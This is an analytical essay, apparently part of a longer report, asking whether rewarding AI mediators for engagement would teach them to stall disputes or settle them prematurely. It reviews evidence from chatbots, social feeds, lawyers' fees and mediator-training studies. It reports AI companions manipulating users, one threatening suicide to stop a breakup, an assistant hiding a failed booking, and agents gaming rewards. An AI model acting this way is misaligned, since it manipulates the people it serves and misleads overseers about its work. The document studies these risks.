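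For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their conversations. Some of the companions repeatedly coaxed users to keep talking or baited them into arguments, and one threatened suicide when a user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

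None of this establishes that training on engagement caused the behaviour. A company could have written instructions that encourage it, or the model could have learned it from romantic fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. Irvine and colleagues documented engagement-based selection at only one of the six apps, Chai, which had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five that manipulated users. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the others may use stronger ones. Still, the differences between apps don't show that more training on engagement leads to more manipulation, as a simple account would predict.

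### What developers say they optimize for

Developers of social chatbots often say openly that they want engagement. Irvine and colleagues call it the inherent goal of a social chatbot, and *CharacterFlywheel* defines its developers' goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement.

Companies that make general-purpose assistants describe their aims differently. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging.

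OpenAI's first aim would suit a mediator, because the parties come to settle a dispute. But OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for most uses of ChatGPT, but if a mediator were judged the same way, a buyer who came back every day to an unresolved dispute would count as a success.

Neither document specifies the rewards its company uses in training. A business building a mediator on one of these models could add its own training, or choose between versions by its own measure of success. In either case, the companies' stated aims would not determine what the mediator learns.

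### From one user to two parties

The four main experiments differ in ways that matter for mediation.

| Experiment | What it optimized | Reinforcement learning? | Real users? | What harm it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Continued chats, accepted replies | No, best of 4 | Yes, in live tests | None |
| BlenderBot | A reply, or a particular kind of reply | No, best of 20 | Only in the training data | Controversial, unfriendly and insincere replies |
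| Meta's social chatbot | Mainly annotators' views of what is engaging | Yes | Yes, in live tests | Unsafe or badly written responses |
| Four simulated settings | User ratings | Yes | No | Lies, manipulation and harmful advice |

None of these studies used reinforcement learning to reward a chatbot directly for keeping users or bringing them back. Peng and colleagues came close with their game characters, but they used a simulated user. The BlenderBot result suggests what such a reward might encourage, and the simulated settings show how far reinforcement learning can push a model when the reward favours bad behaviour. Combining these findings is an inference that nobody has tested yet.

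All of these chatbots also talked to one person at a time, whereas a mediator can get its next reply from either party. If each would answer a given message 70% of the time, at least one will answer 91% of the time. But either party can also end the mediation, and a remark that keeps the buyer arguing could make the seller leave. If each has a 5% chance of leaving in a given round, the chance that the mediation ends in that round is almost 10%.

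To provoke a user, BlenderBot had to say something controversial itself, but a mediator only has to pass on the other party's accusation instead of leaving it out. A judge looking for unfriendly messages might conclude that the mediator was just reporting what that party had said.

Most of these conversations also had no natural end. People who chat with a fictional character for an extra half hour may be getting what they came for, so a longer conversation isn't necessarily a worse one. Only the booking assistant had a task with a clear end, but the error in the booking tool kept it from finishing, and it learned to hide that failure. A stalling mediator would hold back an agreement it could deliver, and none of these experiments gave a chatbot the chance to do that.

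## Do human go-betweens and social feeds that gain from activity keep conflicts going?

Unlike those chatbots, social media feeds are go-betweens for real opponents. A ranking program determines which political posts reach people on the other side, and companies have often ranked posts by how likely people are to respond. Lawyers are also go-betweens, and some earn more the longer a case lasts.

### What Twitter's ranking put in front of people

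In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, share the tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested how this ranking affected the political tweets people saw.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them, hiding the page while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

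The table shows how the tweets chosen for engagement differed from the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the recent tweets varied.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
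| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Anger rose the most. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen for engagement would be angrier than a recent one about 63% of the time. The effect on readers' opinions of their opponents was smaller, but it came from reading only a few tweets. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content.

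Twitter's ranking program selected these tweets but didn't write them, much as a mediator can pass on an accusation without writing it. If the seller writes, "I'll refund half, but you should learn to read a listing," a mediator rewarded for replies may do better by passing on the whole sentence than just the offer.

### Do people simply want the fight?

Hostile posts might spread because users enjoy them. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news organizations and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own.

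Milli and colleagues rule out part of this explanation. Both of their lists depended on whom each person chose to follow, but the most recent tweets were less hostile than those chosen for engagement. To check whether people preferred the angrier tweets, the researchers asked them. On average, participants wanted the political tweets chosen for engagement less than the recent ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that ranking for engagement made people spend more time on the site.

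People may not admit to enjoying a fight. An experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) partly avoids this problem by changing what people saw. The researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable, which suggests that people hadn't mainly come for the fights.

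Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. These were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter had chosen. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before.

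This would be a poor result for a mediator, because a buyer who could choose which messages to receive might avoid the seller's explanation of what the listing said along with the seller's insults. Milli and colleagues got a better result when they used hostility to break ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing readers more of their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they couldn't test how either method would work on a full feed.

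The audit also doesn't establish that engagement ranking makes conflicts last longer, because it measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other party over periods of up to three months. A feed also has no settlement to reach, so it can promote anger without holding back an agreement. X's ranking may not have changed much since the audit. According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a newer study found that the ranking still put engagement first and learned to show people more of what they hated.

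### Facebook's reward for conversation

Facebook tried to reward a better kind of engagement in 2018. In January, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). In April, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, repeated that aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, saying he wanted the feed to be less about consuming media alone.

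Mosseri wrote in his January post that Facebook already used the number of reactions, comments and shares to determine how high a post appeared. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and favour those that "spark conversations". Mosseri presented this as a way to bring people closer together, but a count of comments doesn't distinguish a long quarrel from any other conversation.

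Outsiders have had to rely largely on the press to learn what happened next. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change was making the platform angrier, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now got them more attention. These warnings are serious evidence because the researchers had data nobody outside the company could see. But internal warnings aren't a controlled experiment, and it remains unclear how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from politics at the time.

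The new ranking didn't necessarily increase every kind of engagement. At the end of January 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that people were spending less time on the site. Facebook had announced the ranking only three weeks earlier and planned to introduce it over several months, so this is weak evidence of its eventual effect. Still, a company can accept less total use while rewarding posts that start arguments. A mediation company could likewise be training its agent to provoke replies even as visits fell.

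The leaked documents also suggest that ranking can change what people write, an effect that Milli and colleagues' audit would have missed. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) use a theoretical model of this kind of feedback between ranking and user behaviour to argue that it can increase polarization. The parties to a mediation might adapt in the same way. If the mediator passes on the buyer's angry messages at once but answers calm ones with another question about the stitching, the buyer will learn to write angry messages.

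### Lawyers paid by the hour

Lawyers, unlike feeds, are supposed to end disputes. Charging by the hour gives them something like an engagement reward, because each additional hour of work brings in more money. A *contingency fee*, a share of whatever the client wins, is closer to a resolution bonus.

Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, concluded that hourly fees lead to slower settlements. They compared American states using 1992 data and followed medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingency fees. Tabarrok (2005), in *Give the Lawyer his Cut*, reports that malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in states that restricted contingency fees, and that settlement times in Florida rose by 13% in the 300 days after its 1985 restriction.

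Harder cases take longer, and lawyers may prefer to bill them by the hour. The Florida comparison largely avoids this problem, because the legislature changed the rules for all malpractice cases at once. But the mix of cases could still have changed. Tabarrok reports that plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases without a settlement in states with limits, compared with 5% where lawyers could take their usual third. He takes this as a sign that lawyers on contingency fees turn weak cases away. If so, some of the delay may have come from weaker cases rather than from lawyers dragging out good ones. Between 1980 and 1985, Florida had also made the loser of a malpractice case pay the winner's legal costs, so the fee limit wasn't the only change.

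A more basic weakness is that the fee limit didn't require lawyers to bill by the hour. The 1985 law set a schedule of permissible fees, according to the court ruling *Florida Bar re Amendment to the Code of Professional Responsibility*. Many lawyers could have accepted a smaller share and worked less on each case, which might also have slowed cases down. In *More on Contingent Fees*, Tabarrok (2005) accepts that there could be other explanations, though he thinks a shift to hourly billing is the natural one.

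### Waiting for the courthouse steps

Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, studied class actions, in which one set of lawyers represents a large group of people. Some American courts pay these lawyers a percentage of the settlement, while others pay a standard rate for the hours worked, called the *lodestar* method.

Helland and Klick worked out when a lawyer paid by the hour would want to settle. Let S be the fees the lawyer has built up during negotiations, L the extra fees from a trial, and p the chance of winning. The lawyer keeps S by settling, but risks getting nothing by going to trial, so a trial is worthwhile only if:

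S < p(S + L)

With an even chance of winning, the lawyer gains by going to trial only if the trial would earn more than all the negotiations before it. That is unlikely, since negotiations in the data lasted an average of 896 days and trials 9.5 days. The lawyer therefore does best by negotiating for as long as possible and settling just before the trial. The same policy was best for the mediator in the settle-or-hold model when the number of rounds was capped, for much the same reason.

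The researchers tested this on 407 class actions that ended between 1992 and 1994 in four federal court districts. They compared cases by how often each court office calculated fees by the hour, rather than by how each lawyer was eventually paid, so the difficulty of a particular case was less likely to determine the result. They also accounted for the type of case, since antitrust cases, for example, settled sooner than others.

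Their estimates fit the prediction only loosely. Each month closer to the trial date made settlement about 8% less likely in an office that never paid by the hour, and would make it about 7% more likely in one that always did. On these figures, settlement becomes more likely as the trial approaches only when the hourly share passes about 56%, and just one of the eleven offices was above that, at 59%.

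The main estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than researchers usually require. A second version, which compared cases within six and twelve months of trial, gave a clearer result. Only about 17% of the observations came from cases with a trial date. For the rest, the hourly share made no significant difference to the chance of settling. Helland and Klick conclude that lawyers "systematically" delay, a stronger claim than these results support.

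### Paying for each step

A fee for each procedural act would be the closest human equivalent to rewarding an AI mediator for each exchange. *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* describes such a fee in Detroit in the 1980s, where courts paid appointed defence lawyers $300 for each day of a trial but only $100 for appearing with a client who pleaded guilty. One judge reportedly complained in a legal newspaper that lawyers were passing up guilty pleas for unnecessary trials to earn an easy $300. The courts then changed both fees to $150, so a one-day trial no longer paid more than a plea, but a second day still paid another $150. The incentive is very similar to the mediator's, but one judge's opinion is weak evidence that lawyers acted on it.

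*A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense* (Schwall, 2017) provides much better evidence that how people are paid affects how much they do. South Carolina hires private lawyers for some defendants who can't afford a lawyer, mainly when its public defenders have a conflict of interest. In November 2012 it switched from paying these lawyers by the hour to paying a flat $900 per case, whether or not the case went to trial.

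The lawyers reported 48% fewer hours under the flat fee. Some of that drop could have come from more honest bookkeeping, so Schwall looked separately at time in court, which other people can observe. Lawyers were about a quarter less likely to go to court, and those who did spent about 30% less time there. Together, these effects would cut the average time in court roughly in half.

The extra work under hourly pay had no clear benefit for defendants. Sentences were about three months shorter under the flat fee, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the chance of a guilty outcome didn't appear to change. The study could have missed a small benefit. Still, of the legal studies, this one comes closest to showing that lawyers did more work than a case required. Because the state changed the fee for everyone, lawyers couldn't reserve hourly billing for hard cases, although different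 lawyers may have chosen to take part under the new system. Schwall measured hours worked rather than how many months cases took, so the study doesn't show that hourly pay delayed their resolution.

Paying for results can instead end disputes too early. Calandrillo et al. (2024) argue that contingency fees encourage lawyers to make "quick kills", settling early for less than the client might have won. The lawyer saves weeks of work, while the client bears most of the loss. A mediator agent rewarded for results could similarly push the parties to settle prematurely.

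### What holds lawyers back

A lawyer can see on the first day that delay will pay and choose whether to cause it. Loyalty to the client or fear of professional discipline may lead them not to. An AI mediator would have to learn through training on many disputes that delay is rewarded. These studies measure time and hours, not motives, and a lawyer paid by the hour may sincerely believe that one more hearing will help.

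Clients can also monitor their lawyers. *In Defense of the Billable Hour* argues that companies' in-house lawyers study the hourly bills of the firms they hire and use them to direct the work. Members of a class action have little reason to do this, because each has only a small stake in the case. They also don't choose their lawyers, so a poor reputation with them does the lawyers little harm. Judges must approve the fees, but Helland and Klick cite their own finding that judges check less carefully as courts become busier.

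The buyer and seller in the refund case are more like members of a class action than like a company with its own lawyers. Neither gets a bill for the mediator's extra questions or can compare their case with thousands of others. The developer can make that comparison because it has every transcript, but like a busy judge, it may not have the time.

Lawyers also represent one side, and a delay that increases their fee may sometimes win their client a better deal, whereas a mediator has no client. Human mediators who charge by the hour have a similar financial reason to go slowly, and professional rules generally forbid them to make their fee depend on the result. But lawyers' behaviour is only indirect evidence of how mediators respond to hourly fees.

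## What have AI mediators been trained to do so far, and has stalling been tested?

Researchers were able to study delay among lawyers because courts and legislatures have paid lawyers in different ways. A similar study of AI mediators would train the same agent on different rewards and compare how long its disputes last. But most people who build AI mediators don't train them on a reward.

### Instructions and examples

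The simplest way to make an AI mediator is to write instructions for a ready-made language model, as Hale and Gratch did for the jersey experiment. A small model read each new message and rated, from one to ten, whether the mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. The instructions also told the small model to consider how recently the mediator had stepped in. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, similarly instructed twelve language models to calm arguments on Reddit. Neither team trained its models on disputes, so neither could have taught them to stall by rewarding it.

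A developer can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on examples of the behaviour it should copy. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CC-MEDIATION*, using simulated conversations between people from different cultures, such as two neighbours who disagree about what makes a good neighbour. They trained the models only on interventions that made a speaker more accepting of the other's culture than an intervention written without expert guidance did. Before fine-tuning, language models picked the right moment to step in about a third of the time at best. Afterwards, three models did so more than 91% of the time. The conversations ran for about ten turns, and the models learned by copying, so training did not reward them for prolonging a conversation.

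Reinforcement learning is much rarer. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing* (Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a facilitator for simulated group counselling. The trained part chooses what kind of thing to say next, and a language model puts it into words. The most detailed example for disputes has the same two-part design.

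### A mediator trained to finish

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 972 real Chinese disputes from 15 published books on mediation. Nearly three-quarters concerned neighbours, work, families or land. They used language models to turn each written account into a dialogue that kept to the recorded facts and final agreement.

In their mediator, ProMediAgent, a small model called the planner chooses one of 11 strategies, such as asking what happened, appealing to the law or drawing up an agreement. A larger language model then writes the message. The planner first learned to copy the strategies in the dialogues. It was then trained with REINFORCE, the method described earlier, on 1,000 simulated disputes in which language models played the parties.

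After each of the mediator's messages, another language model acted as judge and chose one of four answers: the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been explicitly resolved. The program asked the judge several times, converted the answers into numbers and used their average as the reward. A dispute ended when the judge considered it resolved or after 20 turns, counting each message from anyone as a turn. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward ten turns away kept 99% of its value.

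Wei and colleagues also measured how far the parties moved on a four-step scale, from denying any responsibility to accepting the settlement.

| Version of the mediator | Disputes settled | Average turns | Average steps moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 68.9% | 12.56 | 0.80 |
| After copying examples | 76.9% | 11.64 | 0.97 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 10.34 | 0.99 |

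Reinforcement learning apparently lowered the average number of turns by helping the mediator settle more of the disputes that used to run out of time, without speeding up the rest. An unsettled dispute ran to the 20-turn limit, so settling more disputes lowers the average by itself. If every failure took 20 turns, the successful disputes averaged about 9.1 turns before reinforcement learning and 9.4 after it.

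Some of the improvement may also reflect the judge's criteria, because the same judge supplied the reward in training and determined which test disputes counted as settled. Eight experienced human mediators reviewed some of the simulated disputes, but these came from a different model that had only received instructions.

The reward could even have encouraged stalling, because the program added up the judge's scores over the whole dispute. Suppose "improved" earned 0.5 points and "resolved" earned 1. A mediator that resolved the dispute with its fourth message would earn 1 point for that message. If messages four through nine only improved matters and the tenth resolved the dispute, it would earn 4 points for those seven messages. The paper doesn't give the real numbers, so the incentive may have been weaker or absent. Stalling is also harder to reward through a judge than through a message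 count, because the judge has to keep rating the situation as improved, which becomes difficult once the parties have little left to discuss.

### Closing a case too early

Wei and colleagues were more concerned about the opposite problem, *short-cut resolution*, in which a mediator gets a superficial agreement without dealing with all the parties' claims. They say models do this by exploiting the reward model to end the dialogue early, often because the models poorly understand the dispute. A reward for completion can encourage this kind of premature settlement.

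In the paper's example, two cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog. She kicked them, and they bit and scratched her legs. ProMediAgent took 14 turns and got both sides to accept that the cats' owner, Mr Li, would pay part of her medical costs. ChatGPT, working from instructions, took 12 turns. Although Mr Li still accepted only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs covered fairly, ChatGPT told Mr Li that he was mainly responsible and announced that both had agreed to compromise, without saying whether he would pay anything. The judge gave both mediators full marks.

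This example shows a weakness in the judge, but it doesn't show that training taught a mediator to exploit it. ChatGPT had never been trained on the judge's scores, and the mediator trained on them was more thorough.

The averages are weak evidence that training may have encouraged superficial settlements. Reinforcement learning raised the share of disputes settled by 14 percentage points but hardly changed how far the parties moved. One model given only instructions moved them further, by 1.09 steps, but settled just 77% of disputes. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward contained no explicit signal about the parties' attitudes, so training gave the model little incentive to improve them.

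### Rewards for welfare and good judgement

Earlier work used much simpler mediators. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that could make moves in a game for any player who agreed to it. Its reward was the total reward of the players who accepted. The test game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Without the mediator, the players almost always betrayed each other. With the mediator, players handed over their decisions about 96% of the time, and when both did so, it cooperated on their behalf about 98% of the time.

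Players could refuse the mediator, which mattered more in larger groups. In a game where ten players could contribute to a shared fund, a mediator trained only to maximize its players' total reward scored 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most players refused it. Ivanov and colleagues then trained it to make accepting it worthwhile for each player, and the score rose to 0.827.

Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated game with three players, the simple mediator scored 0.145 when players could withdraw after every round and 0.963 when they had to commit for ten rounds at a time. Committing players for longer gave the mediator more power, which it used to benefit them because it was rewarded for their welfare. For a mediator rewarded per exchange, the same commitment would lower the drop-out rate and give it more opportunity to stall.

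Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a more recent system, described in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, to decide when to intervene as language models play similar games. They rewarded it only for the players' welfare. It learned to intervene where the players coordinated badly and to stay out where they managed alone. It learned this under two training methods, including one that ignored future rewards, so the researchers attribute the behavior to the reward rather than the training method. The system did less well when the players' instructions differed from those used in training.

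In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) improved a facilitator for groups of three without changing the model's parameters. One language model wrote a rulebook based on recorded conversations, participants' feedback and the groups' results. A second model compared what the facilitator would do under the new rules and the old ones, and its preferences guided the next revision. Some of the finished rules directly discourage stalling, for instance by instructing the facilitator not to re-check or summarize an agreement that the group has already reached.

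The researchers tried the rulebook in 462 live conversations. The facilitator using it spoke 24.7% less often than the one that followed expert-written instructions in earlier groups, and participants reported less friction. Slightly fewer groups reached agreement, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers warn that judging each decision separately, as their method did, rewards restraint without accounting for the effect of a long silence.

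GUIDE also came closest to using an engagement measure. In one of its three tasks, an open discussion, the researchers measured success by the number of messages participants sent. The model that wrote the rules had access to this number, but rulebooks were chosen by comparing the quality of individual interventions. Participants sent an average of 5.86 messages in the live conversations, compared with 6.14 in the earlier groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

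### No direct test

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that trained a mediator on the number of exchanges, return visits or continued use, and so no test of whether such a reward makes a mediator stall. It found such training only in studies of ordinary chatbots, such as the one by Irvine and colleagues. The search didn't look separately for broker agents (AI systems that carry offers between parties or match them), so it is even weaker evidence that nobody has tested those. A company might also have run such an experiment without publishing it.

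### One mediator, several rewards

Much of what a direct test needs already exists. Wei and colleagues have released their code and data, and Chen and colleagues intended their simulator, AgentMediation, for controlled studies of mediation. A researcher would start each training run with the same mediator and simulated disputes, and change only the reward. Each round would be one exchange, with a cap of 20 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99.

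| Reward | Rule | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 10 points at settlement | Settles quickly, sometimes too early |
| Turns | 1 point per round | Never chooses to settle |
| Turns plus bonus | 1 point per round, and 5, 10, 25 or 40 at settlement | Depends on the bonus and the drop-out rate |
| Return visits plus bonus | 2 points if both parties write on the seventh day, and 5 at settlement | Delays many settlements until the seventh day |
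| Guaranteed turns plus bonus | 1 point per round for 20 rounds, even if the dispute has ended, and 5 at settlement | Settles quickly |

The last reward is a control. Like the turn rewards, it is given every round, but the mediator can't increase its total reward by keeping the dispute open. If disputes also became longer under this reward, something other than the incentive to stall would be responsible.

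The settle-or-hold model makes a more specific prediction for the four bonuses, based on its thresholds of 49.3 points at a 1% drop-out rate, 15.8 at 5% and 3.8 at 20%.

| Bonus | 1% drop out | 5% drop out | 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hold | Hold | Settle |
| 10 | Hold | Hold | Settle |
| 25 | Hold | Settle | Settle |
| 40 | Hold | Settle | Settle |

Here "hold" means delaying until the last permitted round, provided the mediator can tell which round that is. The mediator would have to stop stalling at different bonuses for different parties, which a general habit of talking too much wouldn't produce. Bonuses of 15 and 17 would be closer to the 5% threshold, but delaying for one more round would then change the return by less than a tenth of a point, which random variation could hide.

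Return visits need their own test because people who talk for a long time don't necessarily come back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of the chatbot Zo who had the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them, while those with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that rewarding long sessions and rewarding return visits could teach a mediator different habits. To test the return-visit reward, the simulator would need a calendar with one round per day, so that the mediator could suggest continuing tomorrow.

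The first version would need fairly little compute. Reinforcement learning for ProMediAgent took about 16 GPU-hours, so eight reward settings, three drop-out rates and five training runs for each combination would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, or ten days on a server with eight GPUs like the one Wei and colleagues used. But a planner with only 11 strategies has few ways to stall, such as repeatedly asking what happened. A second version should also train the language model that writes the messages, which would take more compute but could reveal less obvious kinds of stalling.

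### Telling stalling from patience

To measure stalling, a researcher has to know when each dispute was ready to settle. The researcher can find out by restarting the simulated parties from each round, as suggested earlier for the refund case. The dispute was ready at the first round in which they usually accept the best available trade, and any later rounds are potential stalling.

The researcher would record these extra rounds, the total number of turns, the share of disputes settled, and how often the mediator reopened an issue that both parties had agreed on. Counting the six stalling acts listed earlier would show what the mediator was doing in the extra rounds. Counting proposals would also help. In the jersey experiment, the AI mediators suggested a trade at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human novices. If a mediator made far fewer suggestions once a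 dispute was ready, there would be strong reason to suspect it of stalling.

Some delays are useful, so people should also judge the transcripts. Experienced mediators could read a dispute up to a random point, without knowing the reward or how much longer the dispute lasted, and say whether they would ask a question, wait or propose terms. The eight mediators who worked with Wei and colleagues agreed with each other 87% of the time on whether a dispute was complete. They might agree less on the best next step, so each transcript would need several raters.

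Differences in difficulty between disputes could also distort the results. Wei and colleagues found that disputes with more parties took more turns. The researcher should therefore give each trained mediator the same test disputes and compare the results dispute by dispute. The set should include easy disputes, ones that need a missing fact or time for the parties to calm down, and some in which no deal is possible. Stalling would lengthen even the easy disputes, whereas a mediator that had only become more thorough would spend its extra turns mostly on the hard ones.

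The comparison should also include the mediator before reinforcement learning, because a mediator can be slow without being rewarded for it. In the ProMediConv tests, Wisdom-Interrogatory, a legal language model, gave such generic replies that conversations stagnated. It averaged 15 turns and settled only 54% of disputes.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be if a mediator rewarded for turns resolved disputes that were ready to settle as promptly as one rewarded for completion. Before accepting that result, the researcher should use the same simulator to test a mediator scripted to stall. If the scripted mediator earns more reward than the trained one, there is an incentive to stall, but training hasn't taught the mediator to follow it. If it doesn't, the experiment never created that incentive.

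Longer disputes alone would not confirm the hypothesis. If the guaranteed-turns mediator took as long, or if the size of the bonus made no difference, the settle-or-hold model would be the wrong explanation. The hypothesis would also lose support if the human raters judged most of the extra rounds useful and the resulting agreements dealt with more of the parties' claims. If only the mediators with no bonus stalled, the danger would be real, but even a small bonus would prevent it.

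### Parties who never tire

Whether the simulated parties walk away could determine the experiment's result before training begins. In ProMediConv, nobody walked away, so a dispute could fail only by reaching the turn limit. In the jersey experiment, roughly half the disputes ended in a walk-out. With no drop-out and a discount factor of 0.999, the settlement bonus would have to exceed 999 points before settling became the better choice. Every mediator in the turns-plus-bonus group would then have a reason to stall, and the experiment would exaggerate the danger of stalling.

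Simulated parties may also be too agreeable, which would bias the result in the other direction. When Wei and colleagues had the mediator choose its strategies at random, 67.7% of disputes still ended in a settlement. Parties this willing to agree might settle even if the mediator tried to delay them.

Adding a fixed drop-out rate would solve only part of the problem, because real people probably become more likely to leave each time the mediator asks about the stitching. The researcher could have people argue the refund case with a scripted mediator that starts to stall once the parties are ready, record when they give up, and use those rates in the simulator. The trained mediators would still eventually need a test with people. Li and colleagues found that their results with simulated Reddit users followed different trends from their main evaluation, and concluded that models behave differently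 when they generate both sides of a conversation.

The researcher should also vary what participants lose by leaving, to see how much longer they stay when more is at stake than the bonus of up to $3 that Hale and Gratch offered sellers for a good deal.

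## Which training signals reduce the risk, and what does each cost?

The simplest way to remove the incentive to stall is to leave engagement out of the reward. But the mediator still needs a training signal, and some of the alternatives would teach it to settle disputes too early.

### Three rewards for the same dispute

Suppose an agreement between a buyer and seller has a 40% chance of holding after one round of talks. After two to six rounds the chance rises to 60%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 92%, and further rounds don't improve it. These figures are illustrative. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody drops out and the developer doesn't discount later rewards. The last three columns show the mediator's average return if it stops after a given round.

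| Rounds | Chance of holding | 10 for any signature, minus 0.8 per round | 10 if the agreement holds, minus 0.8 per round | 10 if the agreement holds, plus 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 9.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.6 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 85% | 6.8 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 92% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| 20 (the cap) | 92% | −6.0 | −6.8 | 29.2 |

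Suppose a mediator loses 0.8 points for each round of talks. If it earns 10 points for any signed agreement, it scores highest by stopping after one round, when six in ten agreements will fail. If it earns the 10 points only when the agreement holds, it scores highest by stopping after four. The fourth round raises the chance of holding by 10 percentage points, which adds 1 point to the expected reward, while a fifth would add only 0.5, less than the deduction. If the developer replaces the deduction with an engagement reward of 1 point per round, the mediator scores highest by continuing to the cap, fourteen rounds after the talks stopped improving the agreement.

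Any charge between 0.5 and 1 point per round leads to the same four rounds. Even without a charge, a drop-out rate of 5% and a discount factor of 0.99 would make four rounds slightly better than five. That drop-out rate and discount factor wouldn't fix the version with the engagement reward, because a bonus worth at most 9.2 points is still below the settle-or-hold threshold of 15.8.

### A charge for every round, or a flat fee

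A penalty discourages delay only if it is larger than the reward for delaying. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to push boxes into a hole on a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points per step, a penalty meant to make it finish quickly. The episode ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole. Agents trained to look far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera to keep the episode going and score twice. The reward for the second box equaled the penalty for 100 steps, so such a small penalty could hardly have deterred them.

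A large per-round charge can make the mediator give up on hard disputes. Suppose it could be sure of settling one, but only in round 14. At 0.8 points per round, the charges would exceed the reward for settling and leave it with −1.2 points. If it drove the parties away in the first round, it would lose only 0.8. A penalty for walk-outs could correct this, but it would bring back the incentive to put off risky proposals.

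Some human mediators charge a flat fee instead of billing by the hour. In *Contingency fees for mediators* (2008), a mediator who does this says it gives the parties certainty, since they already face open-ended hourly bills from their lawyers. A flat fee gives a person with other things to do a reason to finish. South Carolina's defence lawyers reported about half as many hours after the state switched to a flat fee.

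If an AI mediator earns 10 points for every dispute, however it ends, it has no reason to finish. Every return equals the average, so training doesn't strengthen or weaken any behavior. Subtracting points for each round would give the mediator a reason to finish, but no reason to prefer a settlement to a walk-out.

### Paying for the signature

If a mediator gets a resolution bonus and no engagement reward, even slight discounting of future rewards makes settling as soon as the parties will sign its best strategy. The closest evidence is from ProMediAgent, which settled more simulated disputes with the help of a related reward, though its developers worried about short-cut resolution.

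Failed agreements can earn the mediator more than durable ones. If the parties come back every time an agreement fails, a mediator that always settles after one round collects an average of 2.5 signatures before an agreement holds. At 9.2 points each, that is 23 points. A mediator that takes four rounds collects about 1.2 signatures at 6.8 points each, or about 8 points. The quick mediator keeps the dispute open through a series of short cases, each of which looks efficient in the logs.

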